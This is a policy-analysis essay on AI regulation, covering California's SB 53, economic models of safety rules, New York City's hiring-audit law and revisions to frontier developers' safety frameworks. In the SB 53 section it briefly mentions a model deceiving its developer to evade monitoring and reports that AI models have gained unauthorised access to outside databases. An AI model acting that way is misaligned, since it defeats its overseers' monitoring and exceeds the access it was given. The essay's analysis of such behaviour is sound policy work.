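Legislators wrote in the opening findings of SB 53 that they intended to create more transparency, and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, explains the reasoning. If governments regulate early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may get hurt. SB 53 is meant to reduce this dilemma by generating evidence. It lets developers design their own precautions, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what they did so that officials can check it and write better rules later.

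From January 2027, the law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report on incidents, and the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions of the models and companies covered. New York's office must begin annual reports in January 2028 and can recommend amendments to that state's act. If these reports and recommendations lead to better rules, a document that changes nothing at the developer this year could still reduce risk later. Repealing a rule that had produced only paper compliance would then lose that benefit.

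The argument depends on the documents being accurate. German banks understated their risks when a low estimate let them hold less capital. SB 53 doesn't create such a direct incentive, because a developer that reports a dangerous capability doesn't have to pay more or delay the model, unless it has committed to do so in its own framework. But once legislators use the reports to decide whether stricter rules are necessary, developers will have more reason to make their models look safe.

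SB 53 also relies more on trust in developers than on checks of what they write. It doesn't require an audit or have the state test models. Developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries and incident reports are confidential. The public gets only anonymised totals. Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

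The definition of an incident in California's SB 53 is a particular weakness. During drafting, legislators narrowed several categories to events that cause actual harm. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it results in death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, which is reportable even if nobody gets hurt. Singer and colleagues note that AI models have already gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Many such break-ins would fall outside SB 53's definition if they caused no injuries and involved no deception of the developer. The European code, by contrast, requires a developer to report the theft of a model within five days as a serious security breach.

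A near miss can reveal a danger before anyone dies, as one at United Airlines did in 1974. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most near misses involving the most powerful models, though it encourages them to report incidents involving less powerful ones.

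## What do economic models of AI regulation predict?

Most of these duties have applied for less than two years or have not started yet, so there is little evidence of how companies respond to them. Some researchers have tried to predict the response with mathematical models, in which each company chooses the safety spending that maximises its own profit, given what it expects the others to do. Three recent models give different results. In one, a weak safety rule can make AI less safe. In another, a documentation rule helps, but companies still do much less than they should. In the third, safety rules never reduce the total investment in safety.

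### A weak rule that backfires

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines a developer that trains a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it for one use, such as screening patients. The developer invests in safety first. The specialist sees how safe the model is, invests further in safety and sells the product. The two companies share the revenue, which is higher for a safer product.

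In the simplest version, safety is a single number and the only thing customers pay for. Let x be the safety that the developer builds in and y the safety that the specialist adds. Suppose that revenue equals total safety, that the companies split it equally, and that each company's cost is the square of what it contributes:

developer's payoff = (x + y)/2 − x²

specialist's payoff = (x + y)/2 − y²

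Each company invests in safety until the last unit costs as much as that unit brings in. For the developer, this means 2x = 0.5, so x = 0.25. The specialist invests the same amount, so total safety is 0.5 and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have a safety level of at least 0.4. The product already exceeds this level, but the rule changes what happens if the developer invests nothing. Without the rule, the specialist would still add only 0.25, so total safety would be 0.25 and the developer would earn 0.125. With the rule, the specialist must reach 0.4 alone or withdraw the product. It complies, because it still earns 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04. The developer then earns 0.2 without investing, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before the rule. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

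The same calculation for other floors gives different results:

| Minimum safety for the specialist's product | Developer's payoff if it invests 0.25 | Developer's payoff if it invests as little as it can | Developer invests | Specialist adds | Total safety | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
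| 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0 |

A floor of 0.3 changes nothing, because half of 0.3 is too little revenue to make up for what the developer would lose by stopping. The developer stops only if the floor is above 0.375. A floor of 0.6 raises safety, even though the developer cuts its own investment by about four-fifths. The developer still invests just enough for the specialist to break even, because otherwise the specialist would lose money and withdraw. So floors between 0.375 and 0.5 make the product less safe, and floors above 0.5 make it safer (up to 2, where neither company can make a profit).

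A floor of 0.4 causes crowding out in the strict sense, even though nobody fakes a document or neglects a legal duty. The specialist obeys the rule and works harder than before. Together the two companies spend more on safety, 0.16 compared with 0.125, but they get less safety because one company now does all the work and each additional unit costs it more than the last.

Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed revenue split that gives something to both companies, some safety floor below the unregulated level backfires. The range of harmful floors is narrower if the developer gets less. A developer with 20% of the revenue would stop investing only if the floor were above 0.45.

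The companies may be able to avoid the problem by negotiating. In the full model, they agree on the split after the regulator announces the rule, and they might choose the split with the highest total payoff. With a floor of 0.4, they could give the developer slightly less than 40% of the revenue. The developer would then invest a little under 0.2, which would cost so little that it would no longer gain by stopping, and the specialist would invest enough to keep safety at 0.5. Together the companies would earn about 0.37, compared with at most 0.32 if safety fell to 0.4.

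This solution stops working when the floor is closer to 0.5, because the developer then loses very little revenue by doing less. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the floor is 0.49, the developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue, and safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. With this kind of negotiation, floors below about 0.44 do no harm, so the rule can reduce safety by at most about 0.06. Crowding out is therefore possible in a wide range of cases, but it may be small if the companies can easily renegotiate.

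They also simulated a more realistic version in which customers pay for performance as well as safety. In one example with three specialists, a floor on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe and reduced the combined safety of all three. Adding a floor on the developer prevented this.

### Why companies might want to be regulated

In the same model, regulation can also increase both safety and profits. Suppose the companies again split revenue equally, but the regulator now requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1. Each company contributes 0.5 and earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Without a rule, safety would be half as high and each company would earn 0.1875.

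They don't do this voluntarily because each company pays the full cost of its safety work and gets only half of the revenue from it. Both would benefit from an agreement to contribute 0.5 each. But once the developer invests its 0.5, the specialist can earn 0.3125 by adding only 0.25, which leaves the developer with 0.125. The developer expects this, so it doesn't invest 0.5. A legal requirement solves the problem by making the specialist's promise credible.

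Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. Their equations also allow a more cynical explanation, that the developer would do best under a rule that applied only to the specialist. If the regulator required the product to reach 1 but set no minimum for the developer, the developer would invest about 0.29 and earn 0.41, while the specialist would only break even.

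A floor on the developer alone doesn't backfire in this example. If the developer had to reach 0.5, the specialist would still add 0.25, and safety would rise to 0.75. The European and American laws on frontier AI put their duties on developers, so the model does not predict that they will make AI less safe. In the model, a law could backfire if it regulates only the companies that adapt or use AI, such as hospitals, banks or employers.

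The model also depends on customers paying for safety. Customers might plausibly pay for a medical tool that is less likely to misdiagnose their patients, but they are much less likely to pay to reduce the risk that an AI model helps a stranger build a weapon, because they gain almost nothing from that precaution. If no customer pays for safety and nothing else rewards it, neither company invests in safety without a rule, so a rule has no investment to crowd out.

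### Meeting the documentation floor exactly

In that model, the regulator can measure safety directly. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, instead study a rule that lets a customer buy an AI system only if it meets a minimum standard of auditability, for example through its documentation and test logs. The vendor chooses how auditable to make the system and, separately, how much to spend on mitigation, meaning work that makes harm less likely. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the system. If harm occurs, the regulator can penalise the vendor only if there is evidence, which both auditability and monitoring make more likely.

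In Burnat and Davidson's model, the vendor meets the minimum standard exactly, because going further would cost money and help the regulator punish it. Its spending on mitigation depends on how likely it is to be caught, so it may spend far too little even though its paperwork is perfect. They call this proxy compliance.

Their example starts with a 60% chance of harm. Mitigation of a reduces this chance to 0.6 − a and costs a²/2. If harm costs society 1, the best choice is a = 0.6, because spending 0.18 prevents an expected loss of 0.6. But the vendor pays a penalty of 1 only when there is evidence. If the minimum standard is 0.2 and the customer doesn't monitor at all, the probability of evidence is

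1 − exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.18

The vendor increases mitigation until the last unit costs as much as it saves in expected penalties, so it chooses a = 0.18. In effect, it acts as if the harm were less than a fifth of its actual size.

Monitoring helps somewhat. A customer that finds evidence of a problem may be able to get compensation or take its business elsewhere, but only if it can credibly threaten to leave. In the example, a customer with evidence can recover a tenth of its loss when switching costs are high and half when they are lower.

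| | Customer's monitoring | Vendor's mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audit | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| Lower switching costs, no independent audit | 0.10 | 0.33 | 27% |
| Lower switching costs and independent audits | 0 | 0.60 | 0% |

The result in the last row is due almost entirely to the audits. In this example, audits that raised the probability of evidence from 18% to 60% would produce full mitigation, however hard it was to switch vendors. Burnat and Davidson add that an auditor who depends on the vendor would contribute little.

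They describe two other remedies that don't rely on evidence the vendor controls: making the vendor directly liable for harm and requiring incident reports. Reporting helps only to the extent that useful reports reach the regulator, so a narrow definition of an incident, like the one in California's SB 53, would make it less effective.

The model might seem to support people who say that documentation rules are worthless or worse. In fact it predicts that a stricter documentation rule makes the system safer. With high switching costs and no audits, its equations give:

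| Minimum standard of auditability | Customer's monitoring | Vendor's mitigation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.09 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 31% |

As the standard rises, the vendor does more mitigation because good records make it easier to punish. The customer checks less because there is less harm to find, but not so much less that it cancels the benefit. This is paper compliance, because a vendor with perfect paperwork does less than half of the mitigation that would be worthwhile. But it isn't crowding out, and repealing the rule would raise the chance of harm. Moving from no standard to a standard of 0.2 costs the vendor about 0.04 in documentation and extra mitigation and reduces expected harm by 0.14, so the rule isn't excessively costly here either.

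These conclusions depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the documents give the regulator useful evidence. If they gave none, a higher standard would cost money without making the system safer. The second is that more documentation never makes mitigation more expensive for the vendor, or vice versa (k = 0 in the multitask model discussed earlier). The model therefore assumes that paperwork doesn't displace safety work, so it can't be used to test for that displacement.

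### A model in which rules do not backfire

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, also models the relationship between a developer and specialists, but concludes that safety floors never reduce total investment in safety. The model has one developer and several competing specialists. All of them can make the AI safer by adding training data, and the specialists bear the cost of accidents. The developer invests first, then negotiates a fee with each specialist. The specialists then invest, and finally compete for customers.

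Each specialist has a target for the total amount of safety training and adds whatever is needed to reach it after the developer has contributed. Suppose the target is 100 units. Even with no rule, the specialist adds 70 if the developer provides 30, and 90 if the developer provides only 10. A regulator that requires a total of 80 changes nothing, because the developer could already rely on the specialist to bring the total to 100. If the regulator requires 120, the total rises to 120 and the developer contributes at least as much as before.

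This explains most of the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues. In their model, a specialist facing no rule adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a developer that does less sells a less safe product and loses revenue. A floor on the specialist removes part of this loss, so the developer stops investing. In Tsoy's model, a developer that does less doesn't make the final product less safe as long as the specialists are still investing, so the floor has no such loss to remove.

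The difference comes from the equations for costs and benefits. Laufer and colleagues assume that each additional unit of safety earns the same revenue but costs the specialist more than the one before, so the specialist stops after adding a certain amount. Tsoy assumes that each additional unit of training data costs the same but prevents fewer accidents than the one before, so the specialist stops when the total amount of data reaches a certain level.

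Whether a developer leaves work to specialists also depends on when they negotiate payment. A developer with many customers may invest so much that the specialists add nothing. Suppose it provides 150 units and the regulator then requires specialists to reach 140. The developer doesn't cut back sharply and leave them to make up the difference, because it negotiates fees after investing, and specialists with more work to do would pay less. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on the split before anyone invests, so the developer can shift work to the specialist without losing any of its share.

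Tsoy also mentions competition between specialists as a difference between the models, though this seems less important for whether a rule backfires. Competition changes the specialists' target, but in the simplified equations Tsoy solves, a specialist's investment doesn't depend on how much its rivals invest.

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| With no rule, what do specialists do if the developer invests less? | Add the same amount as before | Fill the gap, up to their target |
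| When do the companies agree on payment? | Before the developer invests | After the developer invests |
| Effect of a weak floor on specialists | Can reduce safety | None |
| Effect of making the developer invest more | The final product becomes safer | Specialists do less, and the product may be no safer |

The last row matters most for current AI laws, since they regulate developers. Suppose the regulator makes Tsoy's developer provide 50 units when it would have chosen 30. The specialists reduce their contribution from 70 to 50, so the total stays at 100 and the risk doesn't change. The rule makes the product safer only if it requires more than 100 units from the developer alone. Under the assumptions of Laufer and colleagues, the developer's whole 20-unit increase would reach the final product.

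Which assumption is more realistic probably depends on the danger. Tsoy's model covers problems that more training data can steadily reduce, such as toxic language or bad legal advice, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A travel agency that adapts a chatbot may well have a target for how often the chatbot misinforms customers, and do less work to meet it if the underlying model is already accurate. The agency is less likely to have a target for preventing the development of biological weapons, so if the developer neglected that danger, the agency would not make up for it.

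Regulation can have unwanted effects even in Tsoy's model. Strict floors reduce profits, so specialists may decide not to use the AI, or the developer may leave the market. In one extension, the developer also pays for accidents. If most of these new costs come from accidents that better training can't prevent, the companies invest less in safety because the product is less profitable, and accidents per use rise. But the companies also use the AI less, and the equations imply that total accidents still fall.

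### None of the models is fitted to data

Laufer and colleagues set the costs and revenue in their example to 1 for simplicity. Burnat and Davidson describe their numbers as "illustrative rather than calibrated". Tsoy derives formulas without estimating them for any real market. So a fall in safety from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't mean that a weak AI law would make products 20% less safe. The models show which effects are possible and under what conditions.

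Some of this could be tested. If specialists do less safety work after moving to a safer underlying model, they are behaving as Tsoy assumes. If they do the same amount, Laufer and colleagues' assumption is closer to the truth. To test the effect of documentation rules, Burnat and Davidson suggest comparing similar industries that adopt them at different times. They warn that the industries may differ in how dangerous their AI systems are and how capable their regulators are, which could distort the comparison.

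The models are also a poor guide to whether paperwork crowds out safety. Laufer et al. and Tsoy leave out paperwork and assume that the regulator can perfectly enforce a minimum level of safety. Burnat and Davidson include paperwork but leave out competition for engineers' time. A model that included both might predict crowding out.

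## What happened when New York City required audits of hiring software?

Since July 5, 2023, New York City has required employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias every year. The rule, Local Law 144, concerns discrimination, but it took effect two years before the first legal duties on frontier developers. Researchers have therefore had time to study how firms respond to mandatory AI audits. Most of the employers they checked had published no audit, and the law's wording makes it very hard to tell which of those employers were breaking it.

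### An audit without a pass mark

The law covers software that uses machine learning or statistics to produce a simple output, such as a score or a ranking, and that "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's rules define substantial assistance narrowly. The output must be the only factor in the decision, the most important factor, or one the employer uses to overrule other conclusions, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. So two employers could use identical software, and only the one whose recruiters gave the score more weight would need an audit. Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* notes that the law also excludes software that searches for people who haven't applied, and decisions about pay or dismissal.

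An employer may use a covered tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer hires the auditor, who can't have helped develop the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. Auditors don't need the city's approval.

The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, and for combinations of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group

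In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, so the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

For software that scores applicants without selecting them, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide large differences in who gets selected. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the reported ratio is a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers, and nine of them are men, it interviews 9% of the men and 1% of the women, a ratio of about 0.11.

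Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require an employer to stop using a biased tool. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without violating this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process, but the employer usually doesn't have to provide one. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

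Supporters hoped that publicity would lead applicants to avoid employers with bad ratios and lead employers to press their software vendors for fairer products.

### Why a missing audit was not a violation

Wright and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job applicant would. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each.

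| | Employers checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The students may have missed some documents, since employers put them in page footers, lists of legal disclaimers and other odd places, and could email the notices instead. Emails to the employers turned up two more audits. But the pool included some employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, so the rate among similar employers may have been lower than 5%.

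About 95% of these employers posted no audit, but the data don't show how many of them broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such software. It may use the software but give the score too little weight to fall under the law, or it may have had an audit and illegally kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can't tell whether an employer has broken the law or was never subject to it.

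The replies to the emails suggest that many employers relied on the definition. Of the 26 that answered, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some were probably right, but the city gave outsiders no easy way to check. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners, including auditors, in the law's first months. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. The findings call for some caution, because auditors can sell more audits under a broader law and some of the researchers had commented on the city's draft rules. But the text of the final rules supports the findings, since an employer can avoid the law by reporting that its recruiters give slightly more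 weight to another factor than to the tool's output.

### What the published audits left out

Even a willing employer could find it hard to get a good audit. Most employers rent their hiring software from vendors, but the law regulates only the employers. Groves and colleagues found that auditors struggled to get data from both groups. The law doesn't specify how much access an auditor needs, and Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that it leaves the auditor or some future standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer may also exclude data from particular periods, as long as it says so.

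The audits that employers did publish looked good. Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in them, and only nine were below 0.8. Some of the others had to be high, because the group selected most often in each comparison always has a ratio of 1. But auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down an audit that had reported ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the employer may simply have stopped using the tool.

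The most likely explanation is that employers with bad results often kept them private. An applicant who sues for discrimination can use a published ratio of 0.6 as evidence. An employer that posts nothing risks at most $547,500 a year in fines for a single continuing violation, and in practice almost nothing if nobody complains. Publishing was therefore riskiest for the employers whose audits the public most needed to see.

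This incentive may have changed. In 2024, employers also had to worry about the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination. According to National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Hiring Is Here; So Are the Litigation Risks*, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to retreat from cases that challenge practices for disadvantaging a group and don't require proof of intent, and the EEOC reportedly told its staff that September to close such cases. Employers still face private lawsuits, but if fear of the EEOC was the main reason they hid audits, they should now be posting more bad results, and researchers could check whether they are.

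Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue. Many of the audits lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a large disparity. In this invented example, 100 of 300 applicants didn't state their sex:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio for women |
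|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who stated their sex | 50 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
| Applicants who did not | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.33 |
| Everyone | 80 of 150 | 55 of 150 | 0.69 |

The audit would report 0.90, and nobody could calculate the other two ratios. Real applicants with missing data may differ less from the rest, or differ in the opposite direction. Gerchick and colleagues show only that enough data is missing that many apparently fair tools could have ratios below 0.8.

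### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

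The state auditors had no better access to the software than the city did, so the difference seems to come from how carefully each read public documents. The Comptroller blamed the department for not using its own enforcement workbook and not consulting the city's technology office. The 17 are only potential violations, and a court might reject some of them. But companies that had published an audit were presumably among the more cooperative ones, and this comparison leaves out those that had published none.

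The department mostly waited for complaints, but complaints did not reliably reach it. When the state auditors phoned the city's 311 hotline with test questions about hiring software, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. Rejected applicants also have little reason to complain, since they may never learn that the employer used a covered tool.

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools. Demonstrations could be an improvement because they might show whether recruiters give the score as little weight as the employer claims.

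The department gained money, staff and a new research and analytics division in 2026. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, made algorithmic decisions an early focus, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools, so at least some lawyers now take enforcement seriously. But a larger staff won't narrow the exemption, so an employer that truly gives the score little weight still won't have to disclose anything to the public.

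### Did hiring become fairer?

None of these studies measures whether employers discriminated less after July 2023. Wright and colleagues concluded that public data can't show whether the law reduced discrimination, increased it or had no effect. The published audits come from a small and probably favourable selection of employers. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which makes even one company's ratios hard to follow over time.

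A before-and-after comparison could use records of who applied and who was hired at employers that recruit with the same software in New York and in cities without such a law. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders research on how these tools affect employees. If the research covers only employees, it will miss the applicants whom the software rejected.

Without such data, the case is poor evidence of crowding out. If an employer decides the law doesn't cover it and changes nothing, it discriminates as much as it would have without the law (R₁ = R₀). Because it produces no paperwork, it is avoiding the rule rather than complying on paper.

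Crowding out could still have happened at a few employers. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used hiring software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York. That removes any bias in the software, but people then make the decisions. If the software had a ratio of 0.85 for women and the recruiters who replaced it had a ratio of 0.7, the law made hiring less fair, and if those numbers were reversed, it made hiring fairer. Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to measure the recruiters' ratio.

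The law might also have led some employers to stop commissioning voluntary independent audits, because they would now have to publish the results. The interviews contain some evidence that it instead prompted testing. Clients who paid for an audit and hid it broke the law, but they learned something about software they might otherwise never have tested. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help in this way, by making employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them.

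### What carries over to catastrophic risk

The exemption that most weakened New York City's law matters much less for frontier AI. A developer can't avoid California's law by saying that it gives its model little weight, because coverage depends mainly on how much computing power was used in training. The few developers covered are also well known, whereas New York City has to find out which of its many employers use a particular kind of software.

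The difficulty of getting data from vendors matters less too, because the frontier laws regulate the company that holds the model.

The lack of a pass mark is a closer parallel, since American state laws on frontier AI don't set an acceptable level of risk either. But those laws make a developer follow its own framework, whereas an employer in New York can publish a terrible ratio without promising to do anything about it. Illinois has gone further than New York and, since January 2026, has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). Lawmakers can write such a ban because discrimination can be measured statistically. An employer with thousands of applicants can calculate a fairly precise ratio every year, but nobody can calculate a similar rate of near-catastrophes for AI models.

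New York's regulator knew from the law which number to look for, and it still overlooked most of the problems that another government office found in the same documents. Reviewing a frontier developer's risk assessment is harder, because there is no such number to look for and the work requires far more technical knowledge. A state that assigns this work to a general enforcement office should therefore expect to miss even more problems.

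Developers will probably be tempted to hide bad results too, because publishing a worrying test result gives future plaintiffs evidence, just as publishing a low ratio does for an employer. California's confidential reports make it less risky for developers to be candid with the state. But outsiders can't check a confidential report in the same way as a public one, and the Cornell students and *Auditing the Audits* could study New York's law only because employers had to publish their audits.

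## How have AI developers' safety frameworks changed since laws began to require them?

Frontier developers' safety frameworks are public too, and most of the leading companies published one before any law required it, so researchers can compare what the same companies promised before and after the laws took effect. Nobody could do this for hiring software in New York. The companies have weakened many of their commitments, but they started doing so before the laws applied.

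### Promises without a law

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous capabilities and to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13%.

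A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The companies had agreed to publish information for only one of the eight commitments, so a company could keep the others without publishing anything and score zero on them. This matters most for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company has good reasons not to describe its defences against thieves, and some of the signatories hardly develop models. Wang and colleagues want future signatories to report what they did, partly to show whether they did anything they wouldn't have done anyway. Nobody knows whether the White House commitments had that effect, so we can't tell from the scores whether the promises reduced risk.

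Companies have also become more open, and then less open, without a law requiring either change. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their training data, computing power, safety tests and other matters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

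The scores from these years aren't directly comparable. In 2024, the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and the new information in them accounts for much of that year's rise. In 2025, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains, they changed the questions and made several harder. They also scored a different set of companies. But some of the 2025 fall was real. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Wan and colleagues suggest that the biggest companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to seek a very good one.

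If disclosure can fall this much voluntarily, a company that discloses less after a law takes effect isn't necessarily responding to the law.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Safety frameworks also spread voluntarily. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and a group of companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and notes that most AI risk management was still voluntary.

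*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that came out of the Seoul promise against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision for each criterion from the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so most companies could have promised much more by using provisions that others had already written.

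The frameworks were weakest in the areas that outsiders would most want to check. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they relied on words like "severe" without defining them. Nine scored zero on looking for dangers that weren't listed in advance. Most used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks. A company may be more careful than its framework suggests, or it may ignore the framework. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing the model and its tests, even though it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. The criteria are also deliberately demanding for such a young industry. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped the Emirati company G42 write the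 framework that came third.

Vague wording makes it hard to establish that a company broke its own rules. In 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that logs edits to AI companies' policies, alleged that OpenAI had breached its own framework. OpenAI disputed the allegation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is also still unclear what counts as a breach under California's law.

### What companies changed, and what they announced

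*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how frameworks have changed. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies and traced 710 commitments through them. He recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, moved or removed each commitment in the older version, and which commitments in the newer version were new. He counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, when it applied, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose or what would happen as a result.

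Companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for instance, had defined one danger level as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. The next version of its framework referred only to "historical rates". OpenAI had promised to continue enabling external research and government access to its models, but replaced this with a clause leaving outside testing to its own discretion.

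The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of which Meta added in a single revision. If we include them, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. The frameworks therefore weren't simply shrinking, but they may still have become weaker, because a promise to publish another summary is no substitute for a promise to stop training a dangerous model.

Zhu then checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a list of changes or a blog post, disclosed each change. In its list, for example, Microsoft said that it was adjusting how often it updated its framework. In the framework itself, it changed its promise to discuss improvements from every six months to every twelve. Zhu counted this change as silent under his strict standard, because the list didn't show whether the interval had become longer or shorter, but not under his lenient one, because a reader would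 at least have known where to look.

| | Number of changes | Silent, strict standard | Silent, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| New commitments | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

These figures exclude xAI's four revisions, because Zhu found no account of any of them. They also exclude five Anthropic revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic published no such copy for its largest revision.

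The difference between 70% and 52% almost disappears under the lenient standard, so companies seem to have mentioned weakenings nearly as often as improvements, but in vaguer terms. The difference still looks like the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, with companies advertising their improvements and saying less about what they had loosened. However, it rests on only 54 strengthened commitments, two of them at OpenAI, and Zhu does not claim that companies intended to hide anything.

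The coding also calls for some caution. A language model helped with the first pass, Zhu settled the disputed cases, and language models did all the independent checks. All of these models were versions of Claude, made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. When Zhu re-examined the rows on which the coders disagreed, the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The lenient rate is therefore much less certain than its margin of error suggests. Zhu published the old and new wording of every commitment, so readers can check any individual case.

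Zhu recommends requiring each company to list every material change to its safety framework. California requires a justification for changes, and the European code calls for a note on how and why a framework changed, but a company can satisfy either requirement with a paragraph about general themes.

### A second document for the regulator

The new laws have also led companies to write additional documents. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, thirteen days before California's law took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. OpenAI has had a Preparedness Framework since 2023 and published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026.

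A second document could make decoupling easy. The company could show officials a modest framework it is certain to follow, and keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy it can drop at any time. Or it could write an impressive document for officials while its engineers kept using the old one.

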